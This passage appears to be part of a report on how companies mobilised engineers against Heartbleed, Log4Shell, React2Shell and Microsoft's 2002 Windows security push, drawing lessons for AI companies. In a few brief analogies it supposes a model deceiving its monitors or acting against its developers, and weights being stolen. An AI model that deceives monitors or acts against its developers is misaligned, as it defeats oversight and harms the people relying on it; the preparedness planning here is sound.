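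Cloudflare began replacing its customers' certificates on the day the contest opened, eleven days after it learned of the flaw, and finished about a week later. It replaced and revoked more than 100,000, according to its *Heartbleed Revisited*. *The Hidden Costs of Heartbleed* (2014), also by Cloudflare, attributes the delay to the cost of mass revocation. Browsers check for revoked certificates partly by downloading lists from the authorities that issue them. The list for Cloudflare's authority grew from 2 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes, and Cloudflare estimated that the extra traffic would cost about $400,000 a month.

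Akamai was also too confident. After Heartbleed, it offered others the special code it had used for 13 years to protect its customers' keys in memory, but a security researcher soon found holes in it. On Sunday 13 April, Akamai's security chief, Andy Ellis, admitted "we had a bug", as reported in Dark Reading's *Akamai Withdraws Proposed Heartbleed Patch*. The company then planned to replace all its customers' certificates, according to Netcraft's *Revoke the time is nigh*. So two of the best-informed companies had patched before Heartbleed was made public, but still found more work to do in the following week.

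Amazon's cloud business had no such warning. Colm MacCárthaigh, then a principal engineer on the service that spreads traffic across customers' servers, described Amazon's response on Twitter five years later. According to OSNews's summary, the team "basically dropped everything" and hot-patched millions of deployments, correcting the code in running programs without restarting them. Other protective work took further hours and days. This is the clearest description of engineers abandoning their ordinary tasks, but it is a recollection by someone who worked there.

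None of these accounts gives the number of engineers who took part or the date they returned to their usual projects. Cloudflare counted 75 million attacks on its contest server but did not publish how many staff worked on its response. The best evidence about Yahoo comes from outsiders, who found its site still vulnerable 22 hours after the bug was made public.

### How quickly sites patched

The companies did not publish staffing figures, so the nearest available measure of how fast people moved is the time each site took to patch. A site that was safe on Tuesday must have had somebody working on it by then, unless an automatic update patched it.

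Durumeric and colleagues built a scanner that sent each server an empty heartbeat. A patched server ignored it, while a vulnerable one replied with harmless padding, so the test retrieved no private data. From 9 April they scanned the million most popular websites and, separately, random samples of all public internet addresses. In an estimated 6.5 to 10.5 per cent of cases, the scanner stopped too early and marked a vulnerable server as safe, so the true number of vulnerable servers was slightly higher than published.

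"The Matter of Heartbleed" estimates that between 24 and 55 per cent of the encrypted sites in the top million were vulnerable at the start, as were at least 44 of the top 100. For the first day, the paper relies on a scan by another researcher, Al-Bassam, who found only five of the top 100 still exposed 22 hours after the bug was made public. By the time the paper's own scans started, at 48 hours, every site in the top 500 was safe, although elsewhere the paper contradicts this by reporting that Yahoo was still vulnerable after 48 hours. Some of the 44, including Google, had patched before the bug was made public, but most of the others must have patched within a day.

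The first exploit attempt in the researchers' network records came 21 and a half hours after Heartbleed became public, from a computer at the University of Latvia. The researchers found no attempts before publication, but their records covered four networks and only part of the previous two years.

Smaller sites did worse. After two days, 11.5 per cent of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. That share had fallen to 3.1 per cent by 4 June, with nearly all of the improvement in the first two weeks.

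Three weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed, the researchers ran an experiment to try to restart patching. They looked up an email contact for each network that still had vulnerable servers, leaving out devices such as printers that their owners probably could not patch. They split the contacts randomly into two halves, then emailed the first half lists of their vulnerable machines on 28 April and the second half on 7 May. After eight days, 39.5 per cent of the contacts in the first group had started patching, against 26.8 per cent in the second.

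All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey had already known about Heartbleed and acted on it. Most often, they had missed the servers still unpatched or did not control them directly. By late April, another general warning would have done little for these operators, but a list of their own unpatched servers got many of them to resume patching. Incident commanders assign each task to a named person for a similar reason.

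### The certificates that nobody replaced

Replacing keys went far more slowly than patching. Durumeric and colleagues found that, of the top million sites still vulnerable two days after Heartbleed was disclosed, about 73% patched within a month, but only 10.1% installed new certificates. Of the sites that did, about 14% kept the old private key, which made the replacement pointless, and only about 19% revoked the old certificate.

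These were the slower companies, because the most diligent had done everything before the scans began. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, also covered sites that responded promptly. They collected 628,692 valid certificates belonging to sites in the top million from 28 roughly weekly scans of the whole internet, taken from October 2013 to April 2014, and compared them with the certificate authorities' revocation lists.

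To know which certificates needed replacing, researchers had to identify servers that had been vulnerable but no longer were. They looked for servers that supported heartbeats but lacked another feature, a combination that suggested the servers ran OpenSSL. This method identified 98.1 per cent of 8,651 servers that an earlier scan had shown to be vulnerable.

The researchers counted 107,712 certificates whose keys might have leaked. By 30 April, more than three weeks after the bug became public, the owners had replaced 26.7 per cent of them and revoked less than 13 per cent. Owners who replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed left the old one valid in 60 per cent of cases. Popular sites again did better, although popularity had made little difference to whether a site was vulnerable.

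Revocations also fell at weekends. After Heartbleed the number of sites revoking certificates each day rose as much as 40-fold, but it dropped sharply on 13, 20 and 27 April, all Sundays (the second was Easter). Netcraft, an internet monitoring company, saw the same fall on the first weekend. Zhang and colleagues found that 95 per cent of the certificate authorities' revocation lists were less than a day old when downloaded, so the delay came from people rather than the authorities' systems. The data don't show whether those people worked at the websites or at the authorities. By the sixth day, many of the people replacing certificates seem to have been working office hours.

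Zhang and colleagues asked some administrators why they had skipped these steps. Only seven replied, so the answers are anecdotal. Some thought their servers held nothing sensitive. Others believed they were safe because they had patched quickly, forgetting that the flaw had already been open for two years. A few wanted to replace their certificates, but colleagues resisted because they thought it was too complicated.

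Companies may have neglected certificate replacement because it was tedious and less urgent than patching, which would fit the figures, but it also looked less necessary. In 2008, a fault in Debian's version of OpenSSL had made its keys guessable, so they clearly needed replacing. Durumeric and colleagues found that owners of vulnerable servers patched Heartbleed faster than owners had dealt with the Debian fault, but replaced their certificates more slowly. They suspected that many had skipped the work because the theft of a key was only a possibility.

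Patching also had other advantages over revoking certificates. Some operating systems installed the update automatically, and journalists published lists of vulnerable sites. Revocation took manual work, and at least one certificate authority charged for it. A surge probably needs less supervision in its first two days than in the following month, when the alarm has faded and the remaining jobs need an owner and a deadline. An AI company that suspected someone had copied its credentials would have similar work left after closing the hole, and its customers would find it just as hard to see whether that work had been done.

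### Two small permanent teams

OpenSSL had been operating with very few resources. Ben Laurie, a core team member who also worked at Google, told Fairfax, publisher of the *Illawarra Mercury*, that more code review would require more people, and therefore donations of time or money.

Some funding came quickly. In late April 2014 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports free software, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Large technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, paid into a shared fund for neglected software they all depended on, and OpenSSL was among the first projects it supported. In 2020 the Open Source Security Foundation took over this role.

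In July 2014 Google announced Project Zero, a team that looks full time for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, whoever makes it. Google staff had previously done such research alongside their other work, and had found Heartbleed that way. Thousands of companies had relied on OpenSSL without reading its code, and Project Zero employs a few specialists to do that kind of reading all year.

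## How did companies respond to Log4Shell in 2021?

In December 2021, more than seven years after Heartbleed, thousands of companies again learned almost at once that attackers could get into their servers. The vulnerability, Log4Shell, was in Log4j, which programmers build into Java software. This time, many companies did not know which of their servers were at risk.

### A log entry that could run code

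In July 2013 a volunteer sent the Log4j team code that let Log4j look things up while writing a log entry, and the team accepted it. From then on, if an entry contained an instruction in a certain format, Log4j carried out the instruction as well as recording the entry. The instruction could name a computer anywhere on the internet, and Log4j would fetch a program from there and run it.

Software logs much of what strangers send it, such as names typed into a login page. An attacker could type an instruction there that made the server run the attacker's program as soon as it logged the attempt. The attack required no password and no mistake by a user, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave the flaw 10 out of 10, the highest severity score.

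The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) concluded that a reviewer who understood the risks of these lookups could have caught the problem in 2013. The volunteers lacked the resources for such a review.

Engineers could remove the danger by deleting one small file from each copy of Log4j, but finding the copies was much harder. Developers downloaded Log4j 28.6 million times between August and November 2021, and by 14 December almost 7,000 other open-source projects relied on it. A company might have it because its programmers chose it, because another component they chose used it, or because it came inside software the company bought. The Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j, has no list of users to warn. Common scanning tools often missed copies nested several layers deep in other software.

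Some organisations keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components in each program, so that they can find components such as Log4j. The Board spoke to groups representing these organisations, and none reported using the lists to find Log4j. The Board blamed inconsistent descriptions and missing version numbers.

### Four patches in three weeks

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | An engineer at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, reports the flaw to Apache by email |
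| 29 November | Apache's volunteers start reviewing a correction in public |
| 6 December | They post a trial version of the patch |
| 9 December | A Chinese security firm posts part of an exploit on WeChat, and the news reaches Twitter |
| 10 December | Apache releases the patch, version 2.15.0 |
| 14 December | Second flaw, which 2.16.0 corrects |
| 18 December | Third flaw, which 2.17.0 corrects |
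| 28 December | Fourth flaw, which 2.17.1 corrects |

Apache judged it impractical to keep the flaw secret until the patch was ready, because so many people used Log4j. Its volunteers also write code in public, so anyone could read the fix before it could be installed. The Board suspected that the security firm had worked out the flaw from the trial version but could not confirm this. Almost no company had used the fifteen days between the report and the tweets to prepare, whereas in the case of Heartbleed, Google and Cloudflare had quietly patched before the announcement.

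Attackers also seem to have made little use of the fifteen days before the flaw became public. One technology company saw activity on 1 and 2 December that looked like someone testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration, and the Board found no other exploitation before 9 December. Another company saw a surge in scanning less than two hours after disclosure.

Researchers then examined Log4j closely and found more flaws. Engineers who had worked through the weekend to install 2.15.0 everywhere had to start over on Tuesday with 2.16.0, and again the following weekend with 2.17.0. The new flaws were mostly less dangerous, but each time people argued again about whether to upgrade.

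### The first days at four companies

Four companies of very different sizes gave enough detail to reconstruct their first days. Catanese (2021), in *Inside Adyen*, gave a timeline of 10 December at Adyen, a payments company. Shah and Calderon (2021), in *How Cloudflare security responded to Log4j 2 vulnerability*, did the same for Cloudflare. Bonsai's *Log4J Debrief* (2021) covers a small company that runs search engines for other businesses. The longest account is *When security, safety, and urgency all matter*, a 2022 talk by Abby Fuller, a security engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, at the company's re:Invent conference.

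| Company | First warning | Organised response | First round of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adyen | 10 December, 08:05 | The same morning | Whole platform upgraded and checked by 17:45 |
| Cloudflare | 9 December, 16:57 UTC | 10 December, 10:00 UTC | Three affected systems protected by 11:45 UTC |
| Bonsai | Evening of 9 December | Morning of 10 December | All servers restarted by midday on 12 December |
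| AWS | 9 December, 7:40 Pacific time | 13:22 the same day | Temporary patch on all services by 17 December |

Cloudflare opened a formal incident 17 hours after the first outside report, then took an hour and 45 minutes to protect the three Java programs in which it had found the flaw. This resembles the outages at PagerDuty and Google, where deciding to declare an incident took longer than gathering people, although Cloudflare's security staff had already started work on 9 December and spent part of the 17 hours investigating. Some of that time went on a false lead, a report that appeared to show an attacker getting a response from Cloudflare's documentation site. Engineers traced the response to an address that Google owns, and the researcher behind a similar report could not reproduce the attack.

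Adyen reviewed its entire platform in under four hours because it already had a central record of its services and their components. It had tested new versions of its software by 14:05 and finished checking the result at 17:45, nine hours and 40 minutes after its engineers first heard of the flaw. If Adyen used Amsterdam time, they heard about 15 hours after the tweet that alerted Amazon. Timing a response from when a company first heard of a flaw can therefore understate how long attackers had to exploit it.

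Adyen's security team concluded by 10:00 that nobody could exploit the flaw there. For the attack to work, the server has to contact the attacker's computer, and Adyen allowed its servers to make outside connections only where they needed to. Cloudflare had similar restrictions. Both companies upgraded anyway, knowing that they probably had time.

Bonsai's chief executive, Nick Zadrozny, saw the tweets on Thursday evening and alerted his chief technology officer and an engineer in Australia, whose working day was just starting. The chief technology officer tried the published exploits on Bonsai's systems, but they failed, and the team took the night off. On Friday morning four people began work on a full mitigation, which required changing one setting and then restarting every server. To avoid interrupting customers' searches, the engineers could restart only one server at a time in each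 of several hundred groups. They finished on Sunday. Extra staff could have handled more groups at once but could not have restarted any one group faster.

Bonsai's four people are the only exact headcount in these accounts.

### Amazon's three-day call

At about 7:40 in the morning, an Amazon engineer saw a tweet about the vulnerability. He filed a ticket saying he knew only what the tweet said, and sent it to Ghostbusters, a small group of very senior engineers who take over the worst security cases. AWS treats every report as serious until someone proves otherwise, which also gives its staff regular practice. The head of security knew by around 11:00. By 11:48, engineers were installing filters to block messages that looked like the attack, although they had not yet confirmed that the attack worked.

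At 13:22, Fuller opened a conference call that lasted three days. An engineer on the team that maintains Amazon's build tools proposed removing the lookup feature instead of trying to make it safe, because researchers nearly always find more problems near the first one. The group also decided to patch version 1 of Log4j, although nobody had yet shown that it was vulnerable. Both decisions turned out well. When the second and third flaws appeared, Amazon's patch already covered them, and its engineers avoided the repeated upgrades that wore out staff elsewhere.

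That afternoon the responders prepared tickets for every affected team, to go straight to its on-call engineer. They could not patch everything at once, so they divided the work into three waves:

- services that take input directly from customers, the largest groups of servers, services that are slow to update, and components that many others depend on;
- services connected to the network that do not take customer input directly;
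- developers' desktops, test systems and anything without a network connection.

Over the whole response, Amazon paged tens of thousands of on-call engineers, more people than most software companies employ. The figure doesn't measure how long each person worked on the problem, and some may have spent only an hour on it. Many staff were on holiday at the time, and others had just dealt with an outage on 7 December. Senior leaders received briefings twice a day for about ten days.

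At 19:00 Amazon stopped every software build that had nothing to do with Log4j, including builds already under way. A build turns an engineer's code into a program ready to install, and Amazon's build machines were strained by the work of patching millions of servers. Anyone who wanted an exception had to go far up the company's hierarchy. Engineers could still write features but could not release them. An AI company's nearest equivalent would be to move chips from training runs to an urgent safety project, which could start before managers had decided who would work on it.

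At 20:00 Fuller contacted the teams behind EC2, Amazon's service for renting computers. Many EC2 engineers are in Cape Town, where the working day was about to start. They patched the vast majority of EC2 services during the night in Seattle, when few others were using the build machines.

Meanwhile Volker Simonis, an engineer on Amazon's Java team, had written a hot patch, the technique Amazon had used against Heartbleed. *Hotpatch for Apache Log4j* (Nalley, 2021) describes how the patch inserts a small piece of code into each running Java program, so that whenever Log4j tries to look something up, it gets back a fixed, harmless phrase. Amazon tried the patch region by region on 11 December, and AWS released it to the public on the 12th. The responders installed it themselves across the company. Each AWS team normally installs its own patches, but asking thousands of teams to install this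 one too would have taken a long time.

The hot patch was a mitigation, so teams still had to replace Log4j itself. AWS's *Update for Apache Log4j2 Issue (CVE-2021-44228)* (2021) gives completion dates of 12 December for a data-storage service, 13 December for a message queue and 15 December for a machine-learning service. By 17 December, AWS had applied the hot patch to every service but had not finished upgrading the library. Tenable's *Hot Patches for Log4Shell Introduced Multiple Vulnerabilities in Amazon Web Services* reports that researchers later found severe security problems in the hot patches.

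Fuller acknowledged several problems with the response. The on-call engineers who got the tickets mostly dealt with outages and often had never handled a security problem, so they had to find a senior engineer or a manager to ask. She thought Amazon should have paged those people directly. Some teams did not know whether the hot patch excused them from patching, and nobody told them clearly enough that the later flaws did not affect Amazon. AWS did not notify customers publicly until the evening of 10 December, nearly 36 hours after the first ticket, when it published *Apache Log4j2 Issue (CVE-2021-44228)* (2021).

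The problem with the on-call engineers matters for any company that wants to use its rosters for unfamiliar work. On-call rosters list engineers who can keep a service running at any hour, but those engineers may not know how to judge whether a model is deceiving its monitors.

### The Board's inquiry

The Cyber Safety Review Board used interviews and written questions to gather evidence from nearly 80 participants, including software makers, security firms, customers and government departments. It published its report in July 2022.

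Taking part in the Board's review was voluntary, and the Board lists Apple, VMware and Palo Alto Networks among those that declined or did not respond. It did not reach makers of medical devices or home networking equipment during the 90-day review period, and it warned that organisations outside the United States might have had a different experience. Many footnotes identify a witness only by role, such as a senior executive at a security company, so outsiders cannot check what that person said.

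The report's best-known figure is the 33,000 hours that one federal cabinet department spent protecting its own networks from Log4Shell, or about 16 years of work for one person at 2,080 hours a year. The Board does not name the department or say how many staff were involved, but the work would have occupied about 100 people full time for eight weeks, or about 32 for six months. The Board does not present the department as typical.

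Many other organisations told the Board that they had moved many staff onto the response at short notice, often for weeks or months. This delayed other important work, including fixing other vulnerabilities, and contributed to burnout. A surge to fix one flaw can therefore leave a company more exposed to others. The Board feared that, over the longer term, emergencies would use up the money and attention that could have made the next response easier.

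The benefit of the response is much harder to estimate than the cost. Five days after the flaw became public, Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit it, but the Board learned of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. It also found, "somewhat surprisingly", that there was less exploitation than many experts had predicted.

One explanation is that the surge protected systems before attackers could exploit them. The Israeli government's cyber agency, which saw about three million attempts, credited its quick recovery from successful ones to having the right people and resources in place. Another is that experts overestimated the danger. The Board could not settle the question, because many organisations did not record attacks that used Log4j, victims rarely had to report them, and researchers' scans looked much like attacks. Akamai estimated that 57 per cent of the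 first week's activity came from known malicious sources. Attacks continued after the surge. One security company investigated several ransomware cases between January and March 2022, and the Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

Outside pressure seems to have kept some companies working on the flaw. On 17 December the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with it within two weeks. In January the Federal Trade Commission threatened legal action against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data. The Board heard anecdotal reports that this threat prompted considerable work. Like the emails to operators who had not finished patching Heartbleed, the threat reached companies after the initial urgency had faded.

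### What the fast companies already had

The Board found that the organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j and had trained people and working procedures for assessing a threat and calling on the rest of the company. Few could do all of this at the necessary speed. An appendix to its report describes the methods that helped:

- to find Log4j, organisations combined automatic scanners with scripts they wrote themselves, and those with staff who test systems by attacking them had these people search by hand;
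- to protect systems that had no patch yet, they blocked suspicious traffic or deleted the dangerous file;
- to catch attackers, they changed their monitoring to look for signs of the exploit, and shared what they saw with other companies and the government.

The appendix does not measure how much faster any of these methods made a response. *Responding to Novel Security Vulnerabilities* (2022) comes closer to a comparison. It was written by Shoup, Pal and colleagues, who had worked at large companies such as eBay and Fidelity Investments, and published by IT Revolution, which specialises in software management. Pal's summary for QCon, a software conference, sorts companies into three groups.

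| | High performers | Medium performers | Poor performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of where Log4j was | Good | Partial | None at first |
| Situation under control | Within days | Within a month or so | No date given |
| Most of their own applications fixed | In a week or so | Within two months | After months, and only the known ones |
| Tools | Full lists of components, automatic release of new code | Partial lists, partly automatic release | Weak tools, old software |
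| Who looks after security | Developers, with expert advice | Mixed, with some reliance on heroes | Separate departments |

The groups are a practical guide from experienced managers. The summary does not give the number of companies in each group or the sorting method. A company could easily look like a high performer for other reasons, such as having little Java code. Better-run companies probably also have better tools, so the table cannot show whether management or tools made the difference.

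Shoup and colleagues also describe three illustrative timelines that anonymised organisations "could have taken". In the quickest, code-monitoring software lists the affected projects on the morning of 10 December. By noon each project's owner has been sent instructions, and by Sunday every internet-facing application is patched. Developers have to redo the upgrade twice, but most are done by 19 December.

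In the slowest response, the company records Log4Shell as a formal risk and takes its list of Java applications from an inaccurate inventory. More than a hundred people join the first daily meeting, but many of them do not use Java or do not know why they are there. At the end of January it is still unclear which applications need fixing. The company had gathered plenty of people within two working days of the news, but it had no work to give them.

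In a middle case, an unprepared company can slow its own response. Developers write their own scripts to search its code for Log4j, and one script overloads the system that stores the code, so the people repairing the most exposed applications have to wait.

An AI company that wanted to move staff quickly would need its own lists before an emergency. If it suspected a theft, it would want to know where every copy of a model's weights was and who could read them. If a model acted against its developers, the company would need a record of every system the model could log in to. Without these records, a hundred researchers would probably spend their first week compiling them.

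### Faster by 2025?

Four years after Log4Shell, a flaw called React2Shell allowed a similar attack through another free component, React, a library that programmers use to build web pages. The flaw was in the part of React that runs on servers, and Sophos' *React2Shell flaw (CVE-2025-55182) exploited for remote code execution* traces it to the way this part handles data from a visitor's browser. An attacker could take over a server with a single malicious request, according to O'Flaherty (2025) in *The ghost of Christmas past, Log4Shell, looms over a critical new vulnerability*. Like Log4Shell, React2Shell had a severity score of 10.

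Defenders seem to have been better prepared when the flaw became public on 3 December 2025. According to Aviatrix, a security company, someone found it just after Thanksgiving, and within days Vercel, which maintains a popular tool built on React, worked with cloud providers and security firms to prepare mitigations and check patches.

O'Flaherty reports that groups with links to China were exploiting the flaw within hours of the patch. Rapid7 confirmed in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) that a working exploit was public on the afternoon of 4 December, and CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers were using the next morning. JPCERT/CC, Japan's centre for coordinating responses to attacks, describes in *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) one victim that several groups attacked within a short period, which left its website defaced, among other effects.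 Aviatrix puts the number of compromised organisations above 60. Researchers soon found further flaws in React, and the first patch for one of them was incomplete, so some companies had to upgrade more than once, as they had with Log4j.

The US government asked for a faster response to React2Shell than to Log4Shell. CISA first gave federal agencies until 26 December, then brought the deadline forward to 12 December, according to Briefly's news digest *React2Shell Exploitation Escalates into Large-Scale Global Attacks, Forcing Emergency Mitigation*. That was nine days after the announcement. With Log4Shell, CISA took eight days to issue its emergency order and then gave agencies two weeks.

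A deadline does not show when agencies actually patched, and these accounts of React2Shell do not give the hour at which any company took engineers off other work. This evidence therefore does not show that companies now mobilise faster than Adyen or Amazon did in 2021. Attackers have not clearly sped up either, since scanning for Log4Shell began within two hours. The accounts do suggest an improvement in the days before an announcement, when a few large companies can prepare in private. Other companies still start responding only when the vulnerability is announced, which is also when attackers can read about it.

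## What did Microsoft get from stopping Windows development in 2002?

In February 2002 Microsoft stopped developing Windows so that about 8,500 engineers could look for unreported flaws, whereas the responses to Heartbleed and Log4Shell each dealt with a single known flaw. Microsoft later published the number of staff, the planned and actual length of the halt, and its cost, which few companies do. Because more than twenty years have passed, there is also some evidence about how long the benefits of a security push last.

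### From the worms to the memo

Code Red and Nimda attacked Microsoft's software in the summer and autumn of 2001. Both were worms, programs that spread from one computer to another by themselves. Code Red got in through Internet Information Services (IIS), the part of Windows that sends out web pages, and infected more than 300,000 computers, according to eWeek. It used a buffer overrun, in which an attacker sends a program more data than it has reserved memory for, and the excess runs as instructions. TechSpective's *The Business World Owes a Lot to Microsoft Trustworthy Computing* (2014) reports that Gartner, a research firm, advised customers to run away from IIS.

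Microsoft already had a small team, the Secure Windows Initiative, that trained product teams and helped them review their code. Michael Howard, one of its members, wrote in recollections Microsoft published in 2022 that he thought this worked well but could not reach enough teams. Late in 2001 he helped the developers of .NET, Microsoft's new system for building and running programs, try a different approach. They paused their work, took security training and then looked only for flaws until they thought the product was safe to release. Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, told Stevenson of *CODE Magazine* in September 2002 that between one and two thousand people took part.

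Lipner's group copied the method for Windows and got senior approval for a plan and schedule in December. That month Howard spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, and gave him *Writing Secure Code*, which Howard had written with his colleague David LeBlanc. On 15 January 2002 Gates emailed every employee, telling them to "choose security" whenever it competed with new features. He called the wider effort Trustworthy Computing.

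Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted Trustworthy Computing as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top of the company. InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* wrongly dates Gates's memo to January 2001, before the worms. Redmond Magazine's *Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo* reported it in 2002, two days after he sent it.

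The Windows engineers stopped development on 1 February, 17 days after Gates's memo and roughly half a year after Code Red. Microsoft could stop so many people's work that quickly because it had already tried the method on a smaller product, written the textbook and agreed the schedule. The memo mostly gave the planners authority to go ahead. An AI company that wanted to move as fast would also need about half a year to prepare.

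### What the engineers did

Training came first, in the last week of January. Four people did all the teaching, and they filled a hall of about 950 seats ten times. Developers, testers and the program managers who specify what each feature should do took separate courses. The people who write the manuals also attended, according to Microsoft (2003). Training of this kind typically took half a day, which was too short to make anyone an expert. Lipner and Howard thought that carrying out the push was also part of a team's training (*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, 2005).

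The teams began with threat modelling, which means working out on paper how someone might attack each component. A team lists what the component has to protect and every route by which an outsider can reach it, then works out what could go wrong on each route, how likely that is, and what would prevent it. For a shared folder, the thing to protect is the files, the route is the network, and one danger is that a stranger adds a harmful program. A simple defence is to let other people read a new shared folder but not change it. Microsoft made this change, and Lipner found out about it when he tried to copy his own files into a folder on a test version of Windows and got an error message.

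Each kind of worker then reviewed the material they already knew. Cherry (2002) reported during the halt, in *Security Coding Halt, New Hires*, that program managers checked their specifications, developers their code and testers their test plans. Testers also attacked the product to see what would break. Everyone used the threat models to decide where to look first. Although the sample programs that came with Windows don't run as part of it, teams gave them top priority because outside developers copied them into their own products.

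According to Microsoft, threat modelling turned up half the bugs engineers found during the push. Lipner and Howard later reported that their security team ranked it above every other technique. The team thought much less of penetration testing, in which skilled people try to break into a nearly finished product. If the testers find many flaws, the earlier work has failed and the engineers should repeat it. Lipner and Howard describe these rankings as opinions based on anecdotal evidence.

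Before the halt, Lipner's group had built a database in which a named developer had to check each Windows file against a checklist and sign off on it. Windows had a fixed number of files, so the sign-offs gave the push a definite end, which security work usually lacks.

By the end of March the engineers had changed some designs and started fixing the flaws they had found. They made and tested most of the changes after returning to the normal development schedule, so the halt itself mainly produced a list of what needed fixing. Other teams, including Office, Exchange (Microsoft's email server) and SQL Server (its database), held similar halts of one to two months, staggered between March and July, which presumably let the small security team support each in turn.

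### Do the numbers agree?

Gates wrote in a July 2002 email to customers that Microsoft had put the work of more than 8,500 engineers on hold. He said the company had expected the halt to last 30 days, but it took nearly twice that and cost more than $100 million. His account fits the dates, since 1 February to the end of March is 59 days, and it fits Cherry's report of a one-month suspension when the halt began.

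Other figures are higher. Microsoft (2003) reported more than 11,000 Windows engineers and 10 weeks, and Thurrott (2002), in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, reported 10 to 12 weeks. Counting the week of training brings the earlier figure to about nine weeks. Gates mentioned several thousand engineers elsewhere in the company who also took the training, so some of the extra people may have worked outside Windows.

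The cost helps to choose between these versions. If 8,500 people each worked for two months, they did about 1,400 years of work, and $100 million comes to roughly $70,000 per year of work. That is plausible for salaries at the time, with little left over for offices and benefits. If 11,000 people worked for ten weeks, the same money comes to about $47,000 per year of work, which seems too low for software engineers. Gates's figures fit together better, although "more than $100 million" could fit either version.

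Fisher (2002), in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*, called the sum hardly ruinous and compared it with the company's latest quarterly profit of more than $1.5 billion. The halt cost about 7 per cent of that profit. This cost probably excludes any sales Microsoft lost by releasing its products later.

The halt mainly affected the next server version of Windows. Microsoft postponed it in March 2002, according to a timeline by eWeek. In September Lipner still expected it by the end of the year, but it went on sale as Windows Server 2003 on 24 April 2003. The halt accounts directly for two months of that delay. The later slip may have come from the repairs or from the usual lateness of large software projects, and nobody has published a breakdown. Thurrott adds that Microsoft also stopped work on two service packs, bundles of fixes for versions that customers already used, so the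 search for new flaws held up some existing fixes for two months.

### Fewer bulletins, and another worm

Shortly before Windows Server 2003 launched, Dave Aucsmith, a technology chief in Microsoft's security unit, said that if it proved as vulnerable as earlier versions, the company's model for improving security "was wrong", according to eWeek's *Securing Windows Server 2003*.

Microsoft publishes a security bulletin when it patches a vulnerability, so outsiders can count the bulletins. In a 2004 post for Microsoft, Howard gave the counts below, which came from another Gates email.

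| Product | Comparison | Bulletins before | Bulletins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows server | Windows 2000 and Server 2003, first 320 days on sale, critical or important bulletins only | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months on either side of Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000 | 21 months on either side of Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

The model passed Aucsmith's test. If the halt was the only reason Windows had 31 fewer bulletins, Microsoft paid a little over $3 million to avoid each one, and its customers were spared 31 rounds of urgent patching.

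The push probably doesn't account for all of the improvement. Microsoft also rebuilt IIS from scratch, switched off or restricted more than 20 services that had run by default, and used a new compiler setting that blocks many buffer overruns. Shortly before release, its security team ran a separate final review, which changed the default settings again. Some of these changes came out of the push and some did not. The other two rows compare a product with itself at an earlier date, and a product may need fewer patches as it ages because people find the easy flaws first.

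The counting has weaknesses too. Microsoft had no formal severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, so it later rated those bulletins by its own judgement. Russ Cooper, who edited a mailing list on Windows flaws, warned that the company also included unannounced fixes in its service packs, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress*. In 2005, Lipner and Howard thought it "premature" to claim proof, though later in the same paper they called the method effective. Even so, the fall from 40 to 9 is large enough that the work very likely helped.

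The security push helped only customers who had the new versions. In early 2003 a worm called SQL Slammer disrupted the internet by attacking SQL Server, whose team had finished its own push the previous summer. That push had improved the code Microsoft would release next, but the copies already running in thousands of companies did not change until someone updated them. Cooper had seen the same problem in 2002, when a worm spread through SQL Server machines their owners had left open to the internet. He did not think computers were any safer at the end of that year than at the start.

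### Turning a push into a routine

According to TechSpective, Slammer convinced Lipner that Microsoft had to overhaul existing products as well, and that it would be in the security business "forever". Matt Thomlinson, then a Windows developer, complained that the push was not automated and that a team could not easily repeat it in the same way. Lipner's group turned the methods of the pushes into written requirements and took them to the senior executives, and Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, approved them.

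The stoppage led to the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Microsoft formalised it in January 2004, according to eWeek's timeline, and launched it in July 2004, according to Lipner in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. The two dates probably mark different stages.

The SDL spreads the work of the push over the whole life of a product. A security adviser joins each team when it starts planning. The team models threats while designing the product, then runs scanning tools and reviews code while writing it. Two to six months before the product is finished, the central security team, which does not answer to the developers, judges whether the product is ready for customers. Engineers must take security training every year. The rules cover any software that handles personal data, runs in an organisation or connects to a network. They exempt products such as games for very young children.

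The SDL also keeps a short security push near the end of each project. Microsoft held the first one at that stage only because Windows happened to have reached it, but Lipner and Howard concluded that the timing was right because engineers can then check both the finished code and old code that nobody has touched for years. They also thought that pushes on the scale of 2002 would have been much harder without active support from top management. Routine security work needs less of that support because managers have already scheduled the time.

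The routine seems to have worked for the products it covered. Dan Kaminsky, an independent researcher, fed malformed files to several versions of Office. According to Lipner, he found 126 exploitable flaws in Office 2003 and seven potential ones in Office 2010.

### The Board's verdict in 2024

In May 2023 a hacking group that investigators link to China broke into the Microsoft-hosted email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group had a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's servers use to certify that someone has logged in. The intruders could use it, together with another flaw in Microsoft's system, to open almost any Exchange account in the world.

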